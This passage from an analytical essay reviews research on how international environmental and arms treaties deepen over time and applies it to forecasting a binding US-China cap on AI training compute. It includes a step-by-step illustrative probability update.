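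Having the same parties at both stages isn't correlated with success. The US Senate approved the climate convention and then opposed the terms of Kyoto. The landmine ban succeeded quickly because its supporters stopped waiting for the reluctant parties, although this also limited what the ban could achieve.

Most of the successes came after an outside shock, such as the ozone hole or the gassing of Halabja. But shocks came before failures too. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did not lead to inspections of biological laboratories, and NotPetya did not lead to limits on state hacking. Historians of a successful treaty look for the event that caused it, but few people study shocks that didn't produce a treaty.

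These comparisons suggest which features to look for, but they can't show how much each one matters. Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only eleven rows. The cases are also famous, and people remember some of the early agreements mainly because of what came later. Few people would now discuss the Vienna Convention if governments had never agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

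### How often treaties grow

Larger samples include forgotten treaties. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) covers 371 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. By 2015, members had formally changed 38 percent of them. Only 23 percent had gained a protocol, the kind of addition that added binding cuts to the ozone convention. One that never changed is a 1977 ban on manipulating the environment as a weapon, even though people have since developed new ways to do so.

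The proportion depends heavily on what counts as a change. *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries* (Böhmelt, 2026) left out protocols and reported that, in a larger set of 647 treaties, members had amended almost 16 percent at least once by 2015.

A formal change to a treaty is also a much smaller achievement than a hard agreement. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, which analysed the same 647 treaties, counts 70 amendments to the 1946 whaling convention, but the convention's quotas long failed to protect whales. The paper also checked 183 amendments and found that about 60 percent clearly improved environmental protection or the institutions behind it, and another 30 percent probably did. It did not measure the size of the improvements.

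Laurens and colleagues found that members formally changed deeper treaties more often than shallow ones, although supporters of easy agreements often expect governments to start with a shallow treaty and fill it in later. The researchers measured depth by counting how many of eight kinds of restriction each treaty contained, such as limits on production, trade or emissions. Each additional kind went with a 24 percent higher rate of formal change. Depth made almost no difference to how often treaties gained protocols.

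Their results give more support to the claim that institutions help. Treaties that set up regular meetings of governments gained protocols at more than three times the rate of those that didn't, after allowing for the treaty's subject, its depth and how much its members disagreed. Part of this gap may exist because governments that already plan to add protocols are more likely to arrange regular meetings. Committees that brought in scientists, companies or campaigners had no clear effect on protocols.

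Treaties with trade restrictions also tended to grow more. In *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, each additional type of restriction was associated with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more countries joining later, though the link with amendments held only for treaties that included a procedure for amending them. As in the ozone case, restrictions can give companies a reason to want stricter rules and countries outside the treaty a reason to join. When members of an Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish from ships registered elsewhere, the shipowners pressured their governments, and Belize, Honduras and Panama were among the countries that reformed their fishing rules and joined.

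Böhmelt argues that trade can also make treaties less likely to tighten when many members are poorer countries that depend on exporting goods whose production pollutes. These countries suffer badly from environmental damage, which gives them a reason to want stricter rules, but those rules would threaten their income. A country that came to depend on selling AI services or hosting data centres might resist a cap for the same reason.

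These findings may not carry over to AI. All three studies draw on the same database of environmental agreements, so they are not independent evidence. The 647 treaties include 28 on energy and only five on security, and members rarely amended either kind.

The samples also include only treaties that were successfully negotiated. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, point out that some of the hardest problems may never be negotiated at all, or may produce talks but no treaty. A forecaster who starts from treaties alone will therefore expect too much from new negotiations.

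### Broad and soft, or small and strict

Governments that want a demanding agreement can invite everyone and ask for little at first, or begin with a few willing countries and ask for a lot. Downs compared the two approaches using fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions beyond non-binding arbitration, five had vague ones, and ten named a specific sanction, fine or similar procedure.

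The correlation between an agreement's depth and the strength of its enforcement was 0.74, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Downs called his measure of depth crude. It included every change since a treaty's signing, including any that would have happened without it. The correlation also can't show whether enforcement made countries change their behaviour or countries that already intended to change were more willing to accept enforcement.

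Fourteen of the fifty agreements began broad and soft, as the transformationalists recommend, and nearly a third of these appeared to have achieved nothing. Another seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement in this second group was 53 percent deeper on Downs's scale, and the difference remained significant after he controlled for the number of members.

The small agreements' membership grew by 308 percent on average, enough to turn a group of 10 into one of about 41. But with only seven agreements, a single one could account for most of that average. For example, an agreement that grew from 5 members to 100 would contribute 271 of the 308 percentage points.

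Strict enforcement may deter fewer countries than negotiators fear. Bernauer and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that specific duties reduced the number of countries that ratified, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Offers of financial or technical help increased the number.

Evidence on what treaties achieve also favours enforcement and small groups. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a 2022 review of 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly did not. In these fields, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results, while transparency, oversight and complaint procedures made no clear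 difference. Smaller negotiating forums also seemed to do better.

The review found some of its worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards because they face few consequences for breaking them. If so, these governments' signatures are very weak evidence of their intentions.

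The review's main conclusion, that most treaties fail, is too strong. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Poirier, only 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the statistical analysis, and they covered 53 treaties out of more than 250,000. Researchers have studied many of the others too little to tell whether they work. The review also converted different results, such as child labour rates and trade flows, into a common score that reflects how clearly an effect stands out from chance, so a small effect in a large study can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Studies that compare members with non-members will also miss a treaty's effects on both, such as making a clean technology cheaper for everyone.

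The studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating may itself change governments' behaviour, which would support the causal version of the inference. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties that required what they had already begun to do.

### Why a small group can end up with stricter rules

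Downs, Rocke and Barsoom modelled the advantage of starting small in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how this advantage can arise. Each of 31 states wants a different cut in pollution, at one-point intervals from 0 to 30 percent. They change the treaty by one percentage point at a time, and each change needs two-thirds of the members' votes.

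If all 31 states join at the start, a change needs 21 votes. Exactly 21 states want a cut of at least 10 percent, and only 20 want a deeper one, so the treaty stops at 10 percent.

Suppose instead that the 11 states that want the largest cuts, 20 to 30 percent, begin alone. They need 8 votes for each change, and they reach 23 percent. The other 20 states join later, perhaps because they would lose trade by staying out, and try to weaken the treaty. They have enough support to lower the cut to 20 percent but no further, because weakening the treaty also takes 21 votes and only 20 states want a cut below 20 percent. The same 31 states therefore end up with a cut twice as large, because the two-thirds rule makes the treaty hard to strengthen or weaken.

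The advantage depends on the voting rule. With a simple majority, both routes end at 15 percent, the level the state in the middle wants. If every change needs consensus, the treaty that starts with everyone stays at zero, while the 11 founders can fix the cut at 20 percent before the others join. The example also assumes the late joiners have a good reason to accept stricter rules than they would like.

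### Would starting small suit AI?

A small group of states can cover most of the world's AI capability, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. But the founders in the example are the states that want the strictest rules, and the United States and China are among the least willing to accept a cap. Starting with them would be like starting with the states in the example that want cuts of 0 and 1 percent.

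The countries that might be more willing have too little compute for their own cap to matter much. Downs warned that the first members of a small agreement must gain something substantial from it, and that in security an agreement without the reluctant states may accomplish "next to nothing". His example was developing countries agreeing among themselves to ban research on defences against ballistic missiles.

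Willing countries could have more influence if they controlled something the others needed. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so a group that included the Netherlands and Taiwan might sell only to countries that accepted its rules, much as the tuna convention's members closed their markets to outsiders. In practice the United States would have to take part, because American companies design most of the chips and supply much of the equipment. China already faces limits on what it can buy, and no one is offering an agreement that would lift them.

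Starting small looks more promising for rules on how companies test and sell their models. The EU can require companies to assess the risks of any model they offer to European customers, wherever they trained it. Other countries could adopt the same requirements one at a time, and each new adopter would make ignoring them more expensive for developers. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules similarly grew stronger with each new member.

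### A forecasting procedure

The evidence from the cases and the larger samples suggests four steps for a forecaster who has just seen an easy agreement succeed.

1. **Define the hard outcome and a date.** Two people who disagree about AI policy should be able to agree on whether it has happened.
2. **Choose a group of similar past attempts.** The group should include failures, and talks that never produced a treaty.
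3. **Ask how likely the easy agreement was in any case.** The likelier it was, the less it should change the forecast.
4. **Look for costly signs.** These are actions that a government would probably avoid unless it was serious about the hard agreement, such as letting in a rival's inspectors or giving up something it had planned to build.

For a compute cap between the United States and China, a suitable question is whether, by the end of 2031, both governments will have put into effect a binding limit on the compute used to train any AI model, with some means of checking each other's compliance. The limit should be no higher than the compute used in the largest training run completed before they signed. Otherwise, a cap set above every company's plans would count. All the probabilities that follow are illustrative.

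For a starting estimate, the forecaster could use the 23 percent of environmental treaties that gained a protocol. If that took 25 years at a steady pace, the chance in any five years would be about 5 percent:

*1 − 0.77^(5/25) ≈ 0.05*

Cold War arms control gives a higher figure. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first limits on missiles in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test. One agreement in 23 years suggests a chance of roughly 20 percent in any five-year period. But this estimate rests on one case, which is well known because it succeeded, and the limits required little of either side. She gives more weight to the first figure and then lowers it to 3 percent, because most protocols require much less of their members than a cap would.

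The year's easy agreements should barely change her estimate. She thinks the two governments were 95 percent likely to agree on something like the incident channel and the statement on military AI if a cap was coming by 2031, and 85 percent likely if it was not. She treats the two agreements as a single piece of evidence because they came from the same series of meetings. Her estimate rises to about 3.3 percent.

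The new American chip restrictions in November lower her estimate to about 2.4 percent, because she considers them 50 percent likely if a cap was coming and 70 percent likely if it was not. She is now slightly more doubtful about a cap than when she began, despite a year of successful diplomacy on AI.

She can also decide in advance how much future events should change her estimate. The next table lists five events that could happen by the end of 2028 and gives her estimate after each one alone.

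| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance if a cap is coming | Chance if it is not | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another joint declaration on AI | 95% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Government testers exchange methods | 80% | 60% | 3.2% |
| One side reports a serious failure of its own through the incident channel | 30% | 10% | 6.9% |
| Both sides give each other a register of their advanced chips | 50% | 5% | 20% |
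| Both sides admit inspectors to a data centre for a trial | 40% | 2% | 33% |

The last two events would change her estimate most because each government would be giving its main rival information that it normally protects. She should not treat them as independent, which would take her estimate to 83 percent, because a register and a trial inspection would probably be parts of the same deal. If no register has appeared by the end of 2028, she should lower her estimate to about 1.3 percent.

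It also helps to ask how a cap could come about. One set of assumptions that fits her 2.4 percent is a 20 percent chance of a serious AI accident before 2031, an 8 percent chance of a cap if there is one, and a 1 percent chance if there is not:

*0.20 × 0.08 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.024*

On these assumptions, two-thirds of the chance of a cap depends on an accident, so preparation would matter more than her small updates suggest. If governments already had a chip register and a tested way to inspect data centres, the chance of a cap after an accident might be 20 percent instead of 8, which would double her overall estimate to 4.8 percent.

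Finally, she should compare her estimate with published views. Kimmel and Leicht both doubt that the two governments will accept anything so demanding soon. Neither gives a probability, but an estimate of 2 or 3 percent is consistent with both.

When a published forecast does give a number, she should read the exact question before comparing it with hers. A 40 percent chance of "a US-China treaty on AI" by 2031 would not contradict her 2.4 percent for the cap, because such a treaty might only give legal form to the incident channel. If another forecaster gives 15 percent for the same cap, the two can look for the assumption they disagree on. If both put the chance of an accident at 20 percent and the chance of a cap without one at 1 percent, the other forecaster must think an accident would lead to a cap about 71 percent of the time.
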